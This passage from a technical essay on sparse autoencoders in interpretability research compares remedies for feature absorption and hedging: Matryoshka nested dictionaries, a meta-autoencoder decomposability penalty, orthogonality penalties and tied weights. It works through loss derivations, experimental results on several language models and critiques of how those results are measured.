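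To see how this opposes absorption, suppose the parent's latent is in the inner dictionary and the child's is only in the full one. If the child's latent takes over a share δ of the parent, that share is missing from the inner reconstruction whenever both features occur. Using the simplified model from the proof of absorption, with an L1 penalty at each level, the parts of the loss that depend on δ are

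```
inner dictionary:   p11 · δ²  −  λ · p11 · δ
full dictionary:              −  λ · p11 · δ
```

where p11 is the share of inputs with both features. Their sum is lowest at δ = λ, however common the pair is. In a standard autoencoder, complete absorption (δ = 1) has the lowest loss at any λ above zero.

The same reasoning applies to Till's composites if both features have latents in the inner dictionary. Those latents must fire for the inner reconstruction, so a later composite can't replace them. But a common composite could still occupy one of the inner dictionary's latents, which are the scarcest.

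Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on 20 features arranged in a tree, with 20 latents. In a standard autoencoder, the latents for parent features stopped firing when a child feature was present. In the Matryoshka version they kept firing, and the decoder columns closely matched the true features. This version still had an L1 penalty, adjusted during training until the average number of active latents matched the true average of 1.23. Removing absorption therefore did not require a less sparse code.

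They then trained Matryoshka autoencoders with 65,536 latents, 2,048 of them in the smallest inner dictionary, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. In a separate comparison, a meta-autoencoder explained 42% of the variance in the decoder columns for Matryoshka and 55% for BatchTopK. This measure is better evidence about composites for Matryoshka than for OrtSAE, because Matryoshka training doesn't directly penalise similar columns.

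Their ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, are more informative about the cause. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss, absorption increased. It also increased with three nested dictionaries instead of five, and fell slightly with ten. In another version, the errors of the larger dictionaries could no longer change the earlier latents. This reduced absorption further at low L0, though it made other scores worse. All four results are what we would expect if the full dictionary's loss favors absorption and the smaller dictionaries' losses discourage it.

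### More hedging in the inner dictionaries

Each inner dictionary is a narrow autoencoder and therefore prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues found that Matryoshka autoencoders hedge more than standard ones, even though the method reduces absorption. They could improve the balance by adjusting the weights of the different levels, but this eliminated neither problem.

A calculation for one nested pair of features shows why. Suppose the parent appears alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%, as in the earlier hedging example. The inner dictionary has one latent, for the parent, and the full dictionary adds one for the child. The table treats absorption and hedging separately, with an L1 penalty of λ = 0.1 for absorption and none for hedging.

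| Weight of the inner dictionary's loss | Share of the parent that the child's latent absorbs | Tilt of the parent's latent towards the child |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard autoencoder) | 1.00 | 0° |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 1.3° |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 4.7° |
| 1 | 0.10 | 7.0° |

No weight removes both distortions, but an intermediate one keeps both below their worst levels. With equal weights, the tilt is about half the 13° that would be best for the inner dictionary alone, because the full dictionary becomes less accurate when the parent's latent adds some of the child to inputs that don't contain the child.

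Another sign suggests that these latents are not simply the true features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training does not guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels. An autoencoder that reliably found the true features would learn similar latents each time.

### A penalty on latents that are easy to decompose

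Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains a meta-autoencoder alongside the first autoencoder and penalises latents that this second autoencoder can rebuild. For each decoder column, the penalty is

```
exp( − squared error of the rebuilt column / σ² )
```

averaged over all latents and multiplied by a coefficient λ₂. With σ² = 1 and columns of length one, this is 1 for a column that the second autoencoder rebuilds perfectly and 0.37 for one that it can't rebuild at all. A composite of two common features should be easy to rebuild from its parts, so training should discourage it. The two autoencoders take turns, with ten training steps for the first and five for the second.

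The main experiment used layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents in the first autoencoder and 1,800 in the second. Both were BatchTopK autoencoders. Levinson measured co-occurrence with the coefficient φ, the correlation between the firing of two latents:

```
φ = (p_ij − p_i · p_j) / √( p_i (1 − p_i) · p_j (1 − p_j) )
```

Here p_i and p_j are the shares of tokens on which latents i and j fire, and p_ij is the share on which both do. φ is zero if the latents fire independently. At the best setting, λ₂ = 0.3, the average size of φ was 7.5% lower than in an ordinary autoencoder, and the squared error was 9.3% higher. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions raised its prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary autoencoder.

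In a control, Levinson trained the two autoencoders together with λ₂ = 0 and found no systematic change in φ, so joint training alone did not produce the effect. Levinson's results contradict the paper's claim that the effect grows steadily with λ₂, because at λ₂ = 1 the average φ was 3% to 4% higher than for the ordinary autoencoder.

The size of the improvement is uncertain too. The ordinary autoencoder in this comparison had an average φ of 0.00227, but four others that Levinson trained independently averaged 0.00215 and varied very little. If the evaluations were the same, the best setting lowers φ by only about 2% relative to those four.

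More importantly, a lower φ doesn't mean less merging. For example, if a parent feature fires on 25% of inputs and a child fires on 5%, always with the parent, clean latents for the two features have a φ of 0.40. After complete absorption, the two latents never fire together, and φ is −0.11. Absorption therefore reduces the magnitude of φ, and this study counts that reduction as an improvement.

Levinson's examples also concern a different problem, in which one latent covers several meanings of a word. The new method replaced one latent for "too" with separate latents for "excessively" and "also". On Gemma 2 9B, it separated edible cookies from browser cookies. These meanings rarely occur together on one token, so merging them would have done little to reduce the sparsity penalty. On Till's account, a latent for "cookies" in food writing might be a composite of the word and its context, in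 which case the new method would have produced more composites. Average automated interpretability scores rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but specific composites can be easy to describe, so the increase may not reflect less merging.

### Which remedies bear on the cause

The orthogonality and decomposability penalties act directly on the decoder columns, so they would push similar latents apart whether the similarity came from sparsity, training accidents or features that really are similar. Their success shows that autoencoders can work almost as well with more distinct latents, but it doesn't show why the latents were similar before.

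Tied weights give better evidence about the cause because they leave the L1 penalty unchanged and only stop the encoder from selectively silencing a parent's latent. In the nested toy model, silencing that latent reduces the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Absorption disappeared when the weights were tied, which fits Till's diagnosis, although this evidence comes only from toy models. The Matryoshka ablations add evidence from a language model, where absorption rose when the researchers weakened the term that opposes it.

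The drops in reconstruction quality are consistent with this explanation, but they don't measure how strongly training favors merging. On Gemma's layer 20, Matryoshka training explained 3.2 points less variance than BatchTopK, while OrtSAE removed more than half of the absorption with a loss of 0.7 points. Much of Matryoshka's loss may therefore come from making small dictionaries reconstruct the full input, rather than from separating features.

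Only the comparison between L1 and BatchTopK changes the sparsity pressure itself. At the same L0, BatchTopK had 41% less absorption on Gemma and 70% less on Llama. But BatchTopK also avoids shrinkage, and Korznikov and colleagues gave it an extra loss term, which the L1 autoencoder lacked, to prevent dead latents. Repeating the nested toy experiment with λ set to zero, as suggested earlier, would be a cleaner test. If absorption persisted without the penalty, sparsity could not be its only cause.
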